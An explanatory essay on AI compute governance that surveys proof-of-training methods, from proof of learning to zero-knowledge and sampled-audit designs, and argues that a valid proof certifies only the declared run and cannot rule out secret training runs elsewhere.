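# Why cryptographic proofs cannot bound total training compute or rule out unlogged training runs

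## Background: training compute, compute limits and proofs

A cryptographic proof of training is evidence, which an outsider can check by computer, that a particular computation produced an AI model. Researchers have proposed using such proofs to enforce limits on training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication in the number format that AI chips use. A proof can show a lot about the computation it covers, but enforcing a limit also requires showing that the developer did no other computation, which a proof cannot do.

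Suppose a government forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a developer releases a model with a valid proof that training took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth below the limit. The regulator checks the proof and learns that a training run from fixed starting weights and a fixed dataset to fixed final weights really took place, and that it used 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the released weights match the final weights in the proof, the regulator also knows that this run produced the released model.

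The regulator does not know how much computation went into preparing the data, how many earlier attempts the developer discarded, or what the developer used its chips for the week after. The developer may have an undisclosed second model that is five times over the limit, and the proof for the released model would still pass.

Nobody can yet produce such a proof for a model of this size. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimated in June 2026, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, that a deployable proof of concept was about 36 months away. But the state of the technology does not explain the regulator's ignorance in the example, because the example already assumes a perfect proof.

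### Training runs and how to count them

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feed it to the model in batches. At each step, the chips compute the model's predictions for each next token (the forward pass), compare them with the real text, work backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjust every weight slightly. A training run is one continuous process of this kind, from stated starting weights to final weights. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

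Most models need more than one training run. A long first run, called pre-training, gives the model its general knowledge of language, and shorter runs afterwards (post-training) train it to follow instructions or reason through problems.

For a single run there is a handy estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute, adding another 4 FLOP. The model in the opening case might have 100 billion parameters and 13.3 trillion training tokens, so its training would take 6 × 10^11 × 1.33 × 10^13 ≈ 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula suits large dense models, in which every parameter works on every token. Many current models are sparse, meaning they use only a fraction of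 their parameters for each token, so the estimate needs adjusting for them.

The other common method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak arithmetic rate, and their utilization (the share of that peak that the workload achieves). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both methods and, in a worked example, assume that an H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and a utilization of 50%. At those values, the run in the opening case needs about 4.5 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 19 days.

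*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the two methods on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts any method that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. An honest estimate of 8 × 10^24 could therefore correspond to a true figure of 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the limit. A proof of training would be an improvement here because it would replace the estimate with a count of the operations in the committed run.

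### Why laws use compute, and what they require

Legislators mostly worry about what a model can do, and they would like to know before it exists. Training compute is a rough guide because, across many models, the error in predicting text falls smoothly as compute grows. Developers can work out the compute in advance because they must reserve the chips. EU lawmakers gave this as a reason for requiring early notice, writing in Recital 112 of the AI Act that training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources" (reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

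Compute limits are also appealing because they affect few developers, and those few are comparatively easy to find. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that the largest training runs need many specialized chips with fast connections between them, and that these clusters leave a large physical and logistical footprint. Only large organizations can assemble such a cluster.

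Compute is an imperfect measure of danger, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, and post-training can add a lot of ability with relatively few extra operations. Even if the measure were ideal, there would still be the separate question of whether anyone can check a developer's compute figure.

One of the two legal thresholds that have shaped the discussion is in *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, which is in force. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its "cumulative" training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft, among other duties. The Act does not forbid training above the threshold, so the ban in the opening case is stricter than current European law.

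In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times higher. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A later order, Executive Order 14409, calls for a classified benchmarking process to determine which AI systems are "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service.

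Both compute thresholds relied on self-reporting, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues observe. The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it, and to include the information that demonstrates this. The Commission may also designate a model it learns about in another way, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce these duties with fines. But it can fine a provider for failing to report only if somebody notices the failure. Erben and colleagues name two possible problems: a provider may report too little compute for a model it declares, or may not declare the model at all. Proofs of training address the under-reporting of compute for declared models.

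### The vocabulary of proofs

Cryptographers describe such a check as a game between two parties. The Prover must show that it followed a rule, and the Verifier decides whether to believe it. In the opening case, the developer is the Prover and the regulator is the Verifier. Under a treaty, both might be states. Shavit assumes that the Prover is willing to break the rule, but only if it can still appear compliant. This is a sensible assumption for a large company or a government, which has a lot to lose from open defiance.

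A commitment fixes hidden data so that any later change can be detected. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and with a good hash function, finding two files with the same string is infeasible. Suppose a developer publishes the hash of its dataset in March and hands the dataset to an inspector in June. The inspector hashes the dataset again and compares the two strings, which would reveal even a single altered page. In the scheme of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer publishes one hash before training starts, covering the design of the model, the dataset and the starting weights. A commitment binds the developer only to the data it covers, and the developer chooses which data to include.

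A transcript is the record of one training run, and the Verifier checks a proof against it. In Shavit's version, it holds the training data, the settings and a series of intermediate weights. For a run of 1,000 steps, the transcript might contain the order of the batches and the weights after every hundredth step. The Verifier could then load the weights from step 300, repeat the next hundred steps and see whether the result matches the weights recorded for step 400.

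Developers do not want to hand over their data and weights, which are among their most valuable secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs are meant for this problem, since they convince the Verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In a common classroom example, a colour-blind Verifier has two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. She puts both behind her back, either swaps them or leaves them as they are, then shows them again and asks the Prover whether she swapped them. A Prover who can see the colours is right every time. After enough rounds, the Verifier is convinced that the balls differ, but she still doesn't know which one is red.

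Soundness means that a false statement has only a very small probability of passing the check. If the two balls were the same colour, the Prover would have to guess, with a one in two chance of being right in each round and about a one in a million chance of being right in all 20. Proofs of training can make the chance of error much smaller. In one part of the scheme of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor picks 4,605 entries at random from a large table of results and has each one verified. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is at most about 10^-20.

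Soundness applies to a particular statement. Twenty rounds with the balls settle whether those two balls differ, but no number of rounds would show whether the Prover has a third ball in his pocket.

Cryptographers call a proof system "complete" if an honest Prover's proof will pass. A system can be complete in this sense even when the developer's declaration omits most of what the developer did. A *complete declaration*, meaning one that leaves nothing out, is much harder to get.

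### Three claims that sound alike

A press release could describe the opening case as "this run used 8 × 10^24 FLOP", "this model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP in all", or "this developer did nothing above 10^25 FLOP". The first claim is about one run, the second about one model, and the third about everything the developer did. They therefore need different evidence, even though they sound like more and less cautious versions of the same statement.

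Proofs of training are built to support claims about a single transcript, such as the claim that a run used a given amount of compute. The scheme of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues includes a running counter. The proof for each step adds that step's FLOP to the total so far and checks the sum against a ceiling that the developer declared beforehand. If the proof system is sound, a committed run that exceeds its ceiling cannot pass verification, but the counter covers only the steps of that run.

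"This model took X in all" is a claim about a sum. In the widest sense, total training compute is all the compute the developer used to produce the model, including failed experiments, the generation of artificial training data and the training of any "teacher" models whose outputs the new model learned from. Suppose the developer in the opening case had used another model to write part of the dataset, using 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would then be 1.1 × 10^25, above the limit, but the proof for the run of 8 × 10^24 would still be correct. Laws use narrower definitions and differ in which of these items they count. The EU threshold applies to a total of this kind, the cumulative computation behind a model.

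"This developer did nothing above X" is a negative claim about everything that happened on every chip the developer could use. The cluster in the opening case, 10,000 chips that were busy for 19 days, could perform roughly another 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in the rest of the year at the same utilization, which is fifteen times the limit. Evidence about what the cluster did in those 19 days does not cover the other 346, or any second cluster that the regulator does not know about.

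The research literature divides the problem at about the same place. Erben and colleagues discuss checking declared amounts of compute and finding undeclared runs separately, with different methods for each. To find undeclared runs, they first ask who has access to large clusters. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list proof of learning (an early form of proof of training) among the problems of verifying models, and workload verification among the problems of verifying computing hardware. Shavit connects the two problems. He aims to show that a forbidden run did *not* take place "in part" by proving which other runs did. The rest of the evidence has to come from the chips themselves.

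What a regulator needs to verify depends on the rule. If a duty applies to a model on the market, the regulator needs to know the total compute used to train that model. If the rule bans training above a limit, as in the opening case, the regulator needs to know that the developer has not trained above the limit, and that no one else with enough chips to do so has either.

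## How a proof of training works and what it certifies

The most direct way to check a training run is to repeat all of it from the transcript. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power for its audits as all AI developers combined. Proofs of training reduce the Verifier's computation in one of two ways. Either the Verifier repeats only small parts of the run, or the Prover supplies a cryptographic proof that takes far less computation to check than the run required.

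### Proof of learning

*Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes repeating part of the training to settle disputes over who trained a model. A thief who copies the final weights does not have the intermediate weights, so a party that can produce a believable series of them probably did the training.

During training, the Prover keeps a transcript. It saves the weights every k steps as a checkpoint and records the order of the batches, along with settings such as the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the weights).

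When the Verifier repeats the steps between two checkpoints, the result will not match the second one exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the answer, and chips that divide the work do not always add in the same order. If numbers are rounded to three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, but adding the two 4s together first and then adding 8 to 1,000 gives 1,010. Over a whole run these differences grow until two honest repetitions on different chips end with very different weights.

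Over a short segment, the differences that arise from repeating the training stay small, so the Verifier accepts the segment if the two sets of weights differ by less than a fixed tolerance. Jia and colleagues set this tolerance at about a hundredth of the average difference between two models trained independently with the same data and settings.

The Verifier must also decide which segments to repeat. Genuine training changes the weights a little at a time, because large updates overshoot. A forger who has only the final weights must invent a series of updates that leads to them from a plausible random start, and a crude forgery includes a large jump somewhere. Jia and colleagues found that rechecking the one or two largest weight changes in each epoch (a full pass through the dataset) was enough to expose the forgeries they tried.

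Other researchers soon found forgeries that passed verification. Some forgeries used training data crafted so that its updates led from one invented checkpoint to the next, and the Verifier's repetition therefore succeeded. Others falsified only a modest share of the checkpoints and relied on the Verifier lacking the resources to repeat many segments.

Choi and colleagues note that proof of learning was also designed only to defeat forgers who use less computation than the original run. That suits a dispute over theft, since a thief wants to avoid the cost of training. But a developer hiding a breach of a compute limit might be willing to use more computation than the original run did.

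### Proof of training data

Choi and colleagues set a harder standard, proof of training data. The Prover must convince the Verifier that particular data produced a given set of weights, and the protocol should resist forgery by anyone with feasible computing resources. A Verifier who knows the data and the model's size can then work out the training compute.

Choi and colleagues address this partly by preventing the Prover from choosing the starting weights and the order of the data. Training programs generate both from a seed, a short number that determines a long series of random-looking numbers. In their scheme, the Prover must compute the seed from the dataset, so it has to settle on the data before it can know either.

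Deriving the seed from the dataset blocks the manufactured-data attack. To build a batch that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, a forger must know what the weights will be when that batch is used. But changing the batch changes the dataset, which changes the seed, the starting weights and the order of the training data.

They also found a cheap way to test every checkpoint without retraining. Just after a model trains on a passage, it predicts that passage better than similar text it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. They measure this brief overfitting, or memorization, as

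M(d, W) = (average loss on unseen text) − (loss on passage d)

with both losses measured at the weights W. A lower loss is a better prediction, so M is positive when the model predicts passage d unusually well.

Choi and colleagues computed this score for each segment of training data at a series of checkpoints, using three language models: GPT-2 Small and the 70-million- and 1-billion-parameter Pythia models. On average, memorization of a segment peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. The pattern was clearer in the larger Pythia model than in the smaller one, and it persisted when GPT-2 went through the same data twice. It disappeared when they scored a GPT-2 run against a false data order. A verifier could therefore detect a checkpoint that did not result from training on the claimed segment.

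The Verifier can use the same measurement to limit how much of a segment the Prover can have skipped. The Verifier measures how much the memorization of each passage rose during the segment, and finds the level that the lowest tenth of unseen passages fall below. Skipped passages would behave like unseen ones, so a tenth of them would also fall below that level. If only 2% of the passages in the claimed segment do, then at most a fifth of the segment can have been skipped, because a tenth of a fifth is 2%.

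Checks of this kind added as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run, and the combined defences caught every attack then published against proof of learning. Choi and colleagues still describe their methods as "not provably robust", because they tested the methods against known attacks and cannot rule out new ones. An efficient Verifier will miss a Prover who misreports only a few passages. The Verifier also has to see the training data and the weights.

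### Zero-knowledge proofs and what they prove

A zero-knowledge proof shows that hidden values satisfy an exact mathematical relation with public ones. For a full proof of training, the relation is roughly that the Prover holds a dataset, starting weights and final weights that match its published commitments, and that running the declared training algorithm on that dataset from those starting weights produces those final weights. The commitments and the algorithm are public, while the data, the weights and all intermediate values stay hidden.

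The regulator also wants a proof that is short and quick to check, which cryptographers call succinct. Succinctness is separate from zero-knowledge, so a succinct proof might still leak the developer's secrets. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people in the cryptocurrency industry often call a proof zero-knowledge when it is only succinct.

Checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Most of the arithmetic in training is the multiplication of large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the Prover claims that A times B equals C, where each matrix has 16,384 rows and columns. Repeating the calculation would take about 4.4 trillion multiplications. The Verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers r, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare the answer with C times r. This takes about 800 million multiplications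 and will almost certainly expose the error if C is wrong. The method is called Freivalds' algorithm, and zero-knowledge systems apply related methods to numbers that the Prover has committed to but keeps hidden.

All these methods need exact arithmetic. AI chips round their results, so the two sides of the comparison can differ even when C is right. Earlier systems therefore convert the model to whole-number arithmetic first, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues explain, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the chips performed.

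Producing the proof is the slow part. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system for proving full training, needs about 15 minutes for each training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network far smaller than a modern language model. At that rate, proving a million steps one after another would take more than 28 years.

Fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model with a short extra run, is easier to prove. In a popular method called LoRA, the developer freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports a proof that a released model resulted from a public starting model, a declared LoRA procedure and a committed dataset. Proving took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, and checking the final proof took under 0.2 seconds. But each step covered about 2,000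 tokens, whereas a pre-training step covers millions. The proof also doesn't cover the training of the public starting model.

Liang and colleagues also call their October 2026 system, zkLLMPoT, a "proof of training", but it lets a developer prove a different relation, that its committed weights achieve a certain score on an auditor's test texts. The auditor first chooses a measure of performance, such as the error in predicting the next token. The developer then commits to its weights before the auditor reveals the texts, so the developer cannot tailor the model to them. The architecture, texts and score are public, and the weights stay hidden.

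The relation includes no training data or training steps, so the proof takes the same amount of computation however long the training took. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, though Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately, not a complete proof. The system is of little use for enforcing a compute limit, because a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and one trained with 10^26 could both pass as long as each achieved its claimed score.

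The largest models with working proofs have proofs of inference, the running of a finished model, rather than of training. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which proves that a committed set of weights produced a particular reply to a particular request. A customer could use it to check that a provider had not quietly switched to a cheaper model.

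Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a sparse model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. One H100 proved about 110 tokens per second, and a verifier needed about 17 seconds to check the proof for a 1,024-token request (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Proving takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

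The protocol's soundness depends on the software as well as the mathematics. Anthropic's team wrote computer-checked proofs of the protocol's main guarantees, but Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise the paper, the checked protocol and the running code match exactly.

FlashProve's speed does not carry over directly to training. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the provider spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights and can use that one commitment for roughly 16 million requests. Training changes the weights at every step, so each step would need a new commitment. The Prover would also have to prove the backward pass and the weight update, which inference does not involve.

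### A design for the largest training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues aim to prove the pre-training of models with hundreds of billions of parameters. To make this feasible, they prove random samples of the run instead of every operation, and they check the rounded arithmetic the chips actually performed.

The developer's commitments use Merkle trees. To build one, a computer hashes each item in a collection, then hashes the results together in pairs, and keeps pairing and hashing until one hash, the root, is left. The developer can later prove that an item belongs to the collection by supplying one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree, which is about 30 hashes for a billion items.

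Before training, the developer publishes a hash that combines the Merkle roots of the dataset and the starting weights with the hash of a private specification. The specification describes a complete training step, including the model's architecture and the random seeds. The auditor then picks random items from the committed dataset, and the developer runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification. The developer could not have prepared this step in advance, so the proof ties the published hash to a working training program.

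During training, the chips compute Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, that would be 756 roots per step. The developer publishes the roots in a chain and stores the full weights from recent steps. One hundred steps of weights for a model of this size take up 81 terabytes.

All these records come from the developer, who could in principle invent a consistent set for a run that never took place. The auditor therefore installs network taps, devices that hash the messages passing between the servers. When the developer later repeats a step, it must reproduce the messages that the taps recorded. (In Shavit's earlier proposal, logs kept by the chips themselves have a similar role.)

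The auditor can then issue challenges. It first signs off on part of the published chain, so that the developer can no longer alter it, and only then reveals which step and entries it has chosen at random. The developer reloads the weights for that step, repeats the computation and feeds the intermediate values to a proof program. The program checks these values against the committed roots, recalculates the chosen entries and produces a proof that does not reveal the values to the auditor.

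The repeated step has to match the original in every bit, because changing one bit changes the hash. Proof of learning tolerates small differences, but this design requires the chips to add numbers in the same order every time, which slows training.

### How much the sampling catches

The sample of 4,605 entries applies to most matrix multiplications. If 1% of the entries are wrong, each pick has a 0.99 chance of landing on a correct one, so the chance of missing every error is

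0.99^4605 ≈ 8 × 10^-21

Smaller deviations are much more likely to escape detection. The sample misses every wrong entry about 1% of the time if 0.1% of the entries are wrong, and about 63% of the time if 0.01% are wrong. Recalculating an entry takes much more computation for the outputs of attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues check only 500 of those. If 1% of them were wrong, the check would miss the deviation about once in 150 challenges.

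These probabilities apply to a single matrix in a step that the auditor has already chosen to challenge. The auditor cannot challenge every step. By Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' figures, a complete proof of one step at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 7,200 chip-hours, or 0.07% of a training run of 10 million chip-hours. If proofs could use 0.5% of the run's compute, the auditor could check about seven steps. If the developer had falsified 1% of the steps, a random sample of seven would miss all the falsified ones 93% of the time.

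A narrower challenge, which checks one layer in one step, would take about 58 chip-hours, so the same budget would cover more than 850 of them. A developer who falsified every layer in 1% of the steps would then escape detection in about one in 5,000 audits, although one who falsified only a single layer would be much more likely to escape. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a mix of broad and narrow challenges, and estimate that it would use a fraction of a percent of the training budget.

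### The compute counter

The running counter follows a simple rule, in which F_max is the ceiling that the developer committed to before training:

F(t) = F(t−1) + F_step(t), with F(t) ≤ F_max

Here F(t) is the total FLOP after step t, and F_step(t) is the FLOP used by that step, which the proof program computes from the committed specification. Each proof needs only one extra addition and one extra comparison.

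In the opening case, the model has 100 billion parameters. If each batch contains 16 million tokens, one step takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^7, or about 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, and the whole run of about 830,000 steps brings the counter to 8 × 10^24. With a maximum of 10^25, the developer could continue to about step 1,040,000. The next step would push the total over the maximum, so the developer could not produce a valid proof for it.

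### Estimates and demonstrations

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their published design would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of the added cost would come from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order, for which they report a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2% on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model running on eight H100s. They estimate that hashing the intermediate values would add another 0.5 to 1.5% with optimized software.

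The range applies to one way of dividing a model among chips. Large runs often also use tensor parallelism, in which several chips share each matrix multiplication. With current software, fixing the order of addition in tensor parallelism reduces communication speed between the chips by 64 to 89%. The design also does not yet cover sparse models, reinforcement learning after pre-training, or runs spread over several data centres, all of which are common in frontier training.

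The biggest technical risk is the backward pass. As of June 2026, nobody had produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a complete language model in the arithmetic that chips use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' first target is a million-parameter transformer (the standard design for language models), and they accept that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. Their 36-month forecast, which points to mid-2029, depends on progress on 13 open problems, including this one.

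They contrast their overhead with a much higher figure from Baker, Kulp and colleagues, who estimated in 2025 that earlier zero-knowledge methods would multiply the compute needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, a run that took 10,000 chips 19 days would take the same chips about 26,000 years.

But the figures measure different work. The 2 to 10% covers the developer's extra work during training but not the work of producing proofs, which stays low because the auditor checks only a sample of the results. In one typical matrix multiplication of Llama 3.1 405B, checking 4,605 of the 33.6 million results cuts the proving work about 7,300-fold. Circuits built for the chips' arithmetic cut it by roughly another factor of 11. Most of the improvement therefore comes from proving less, which means small or rare deviations can go undetected.

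### What a passing proof allows a Verifier to conclude

The table gives the strongest claim a Verifier could justifiably make after each kind of proof passes. The last row assumes that the June 2026 design works as its developers intend.

| Kind of proof | Sentence that a pass supports |
|---|---|
| Proof of learning | "In the segments we repeated, the recorded training steps lead from each checkpoint to the next, within the tolerance." |
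| Proof of training data | "Training on substantially this dataset produced these weights, unless the developer used a forgery that our tests do not detect." |
| Zero-knowledge proof of full training or fine-tuning | "Running the declared algorithm on the committed data, from the stated starting weights, gives the committed final weights." |
| zkLLMPoT | "The committed model achieves this score on the texts we chose." |
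| FlashProve | "The committed model produced this reply to this request." |
| Design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, with counter | "This committed run followed its declared procedure, apart from any deviations too small or rare for our samples to catch, and used no more than the declared maximum of FLOP." |

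## Why a valid proof says nothing about other runs

Even with a perfect proof of training, the regulator could not tell whether the developer had trained another model in secret, because the proof establishes facts only about the run it covers.

The statement is a relation R between public data x and a hidden transcript w. In the scheme of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, x includes the records from the network taps and the auditor's challenges as well as the published commitments. A valid proof establishes that

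there is a w for which R(x, w) holds

A valid proof shows that some training transcript fits the public record. It covers only that transcript, which does not include the developer's other chips.

### Two worlds that look the same

Comparing two possible worlds shows the consequence. This argument is derived from the definition above, not taken from the literature.

In world A, the developer from the opening case trains only its declared model, using 8 × 10^24 FLOP on one cluster. In world B, it carries out exactly the same run on that cluster and also trains a second model, using 5 × 10^25 FLOP on a cluster in another country.

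The developer in world B has the same transcript of the declared run as the developer in world A. It can therefore publish the same commitments at the same times and give the same answers to every challenge. The network taps on the first cluster record the same messages, because the second cluster uses different cables. If V stands for everything the Verifier receives, V has the same probability distribution in both worlds. For any test T that the Verifier could apply to it,

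P(V passes T in world A) = P(V passes T in world B)

If an honest developer passes the test 99.9% of the time, a developer with a secret model does too, and a stricter test would fail both equally often. Suppose the regulator initially thought there was a 10% chance of a secret run, which is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two developers' pass rates. That ratio is 1, so the chance is still 10% after a valid proof.

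Stronger cryptography would not change this. Soundness prevents false statements from passing, but the statement that a fitting transcript exists is true in both worlds. Checking more steps would make the regulator more certain about the declared run but would not change the 10%. Even if the developer handed over the whole transcript, including every weight and every page of training data, the regulator would hold the same files in both worlds.

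Writing the missing claim into the rule would not solve the problem. Suppose w had to contain a record of everything the developer computed that year, and R required every run in the record to stay below 10^25 FLOP. The developer in world B would submit a record that left out the secret run. A proof can show that the record is consistent, because that depends only on the data, but checking that it is complete requires comparing it with the machines. The network taps in the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues provide this kind of physical observation, but only for the cables on which the auditor has installed them.

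The argument holds only if the secret run does not disturb the declared run. If the developer used the same 10,000 chips for both runs, the declared run would slow down and its commitments would arrive later than in world A. A Verifier who knew how fast the cluster ought to run could notice the delay. But that knowledge would have to come from outside the proof, and it would not help detect a secret run on a second cluster.

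### Counters, absence proofs and public logs

Some existing designs have features that might seem to close the gap, most obviously a running counter that adds up the FLOP of each step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list three ways a developer could understate its compute: training a larger model, using more data, or taking more steps than it declared.

The design makes a larger model, extra data or extra training steps easy to detect. A larger model's weight matrices have dimensions that don't match the commitment. If the developer used ten times the declared data, nine in ten randomly chosen samples would come from outside the committed dataset, so two challenges would expose the extra data 99% of the time. Extra steps cause extra rounds of messages between the servers, which the auditor can detect by comparing the number of rounds with the number of committed steps.

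All of these checks catch a developer that extends the declared run. The developer in world B starts a separate run without changing the declared one, so the counter still correctly ends at 8 × 10^24. The counter also starts at zero regardless of which starting weights the developer supplies. The design does not yet have a complete way to prove where those weights came from.

Cryptography can also prove certain negative claims. Suppose a public register lists all declared runs in increasing order of compute, and the regulator holds a commitment to the list and a proof that the order is correct. The registrar can show that no listed run exceeded 10^25 FLOP by opening the last entry, say 8 × 10^24. The registrar can also show that no listed run used between 3 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 by opening two neighbouring entries, say 2.5 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^24, since no entry can lie between them. In both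 cases, the regulator doesn't see the rest of the list.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose something similar for a single run. A developer could promise in advance that the run will include no reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), and each later proof would confirm that the developer was keeping the promise during that run. The developer could still apply reinforcement learning to the finished model the next day. An absence proof covers only the data in the commitment. In world B the secret run never entered the register, so the statement "No listed run exceeds the limit" is true in both worlds.

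A public log that nobody can edit also cannot show that a developer logged every run. In an append-only log, each new entry contains a hash of the entries before it, so deleting or altering an old entry would create a mismatch with the later hashes. This prevents a developer from denying a run it has already logged, but the developer can still choose not to log a run at all. An omission is visible only where somebody expects an entry. If a log jumps from step 411 to step 413, a reader can tell that step 412 is missing, but no such numbering exists for all the runs that a developer might carry out.

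People have less reason to leave items out of a log if others refuse to accept unlogged items. For example, web browsers such as Chrome reject a website's security certificate unless it comes with signed receipts from public logs. An attacker who obtains a false certificate must either log it, which lets the site's real owner find it, or leave it unlogged and be unable to use it against those browsers.

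Governments could apply the same idea to AI by requiring a proof of training before deployment. Cloud companies could be allowed to host a model only if its developer had proved that training stayed below the limit, and they could use proofs of inference to check that the hosted model was the one in the proof. The developer in world B could then not sell access to its secret model through those companies, which would remove much of the commercial reason for training it.

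Unlike a certificate, which is useless if nobody accepts it, a model can be valuable without customers. The developer could use it for its own research, or a government could use it for espionage. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, observe that checks on public AI products would miss disinformation farms, cyberattacks and unsafe research. Where the law forbids the training itself, as in the opening case, the developer has broken it before deploying the model.

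### Proofs that measure resources

A more serious objection to the two-worlds argument is that some cryptographic methods measure physical resources. If the developer could prove that its chips were fully occupied, it would seem to have none left for a second run. There are four main methods of this kind.

A proof of work shows that somebody did a lot of computation. The Verifier sends a fresh random number, and the Prover looks for an input that, combined with this number, has a hash below a certain target. If the hash function is good, the Prover can do no better than trial and error. If one input in 2^24 (about 16.8 million) succeeds, then 1,000 solutions show that the Prover made roughly 16.8 billion attempts. Bitcoin uses proofs of work so that rewriting its records takes a lot of computation.

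A proof of space shows that somebody is using a lot of storage. The Prover fills the storage with data that would take a long time to regenerate, and the Verifier later asks for the contents of random positions. Quick, correct answers show that the data is stored.

A proof of secure erasure goes further by filling a device's entire memory, so that nothing else can remain in it. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, explain that it was originally meant to clear malware from cheap internet-connected devices that have no secure hardware. In the first practical tests, they found the protocols feasible, though slow devices could take several seconds.

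A verifiable delay function shows that time has passed. The Prover might have to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a large fixed number, and repeat this a million times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so 10,000 chips would finish no sooner than one. The Verifier can check the final answer much faster than the Prover can compute it.

The first three methods set a lower limit on the work or memory that the Prover used, and a delay function sets a lower limit on the sequential time that passed. None of them sets an upper limit by itself. A Prover that has found 2,000 solutions to a hash puzzle can send only 1,000 of them. A Prover with 160 GB of memory can answer questions about 80 GB and use the other 80 GB for something else.

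The same holds for any test based only on the Prover's answers. A Prover that can pass with a given amount of resources can also pass with more, by giving the same answers and keeping the surplus for itself. This is the two-worlds argument with spare capacity in place of the secret run.

Delay functions therefore do less to slow down training than one might hope. A regulator could require an hour-long delay proof between consecutive checkpoints, so that a run with 100 intervals would take at least 100 hours. But a developer with more chips could do more training in each hour, and a secret run would not need any delay proofs.

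### Turning a lower limit into an upper limit

An alibi works because a person cannot be in two places at once. A proof of resource use can serve as an alibi for a machine if the Verifier knows the machine's full capacity and knows that no other machine helped with the answers. For memory, the rule is

hidden memory ≤ C − L + E

Here C is the machine's capacity, L is the amount of memory the proof shows is holding the Verifier's data, and E is the part of that data held on other machines.

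In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested a memory challenge on an H100, which has 80 GB of fast memory. They filled 60 GB of it with random data, then asked for hashes that the chip could compute quickly only if the data was still there. If the chip answers in time without help, at most 80 − 60 = 20 GB is free for hidden work. If the chip secretly had 141 GB, like Nvidia's later H200, 81 GB would be free. If a second H100 held all 60 GB of challenge data and answered for the first, the first chip's whole 80 GB would be free.

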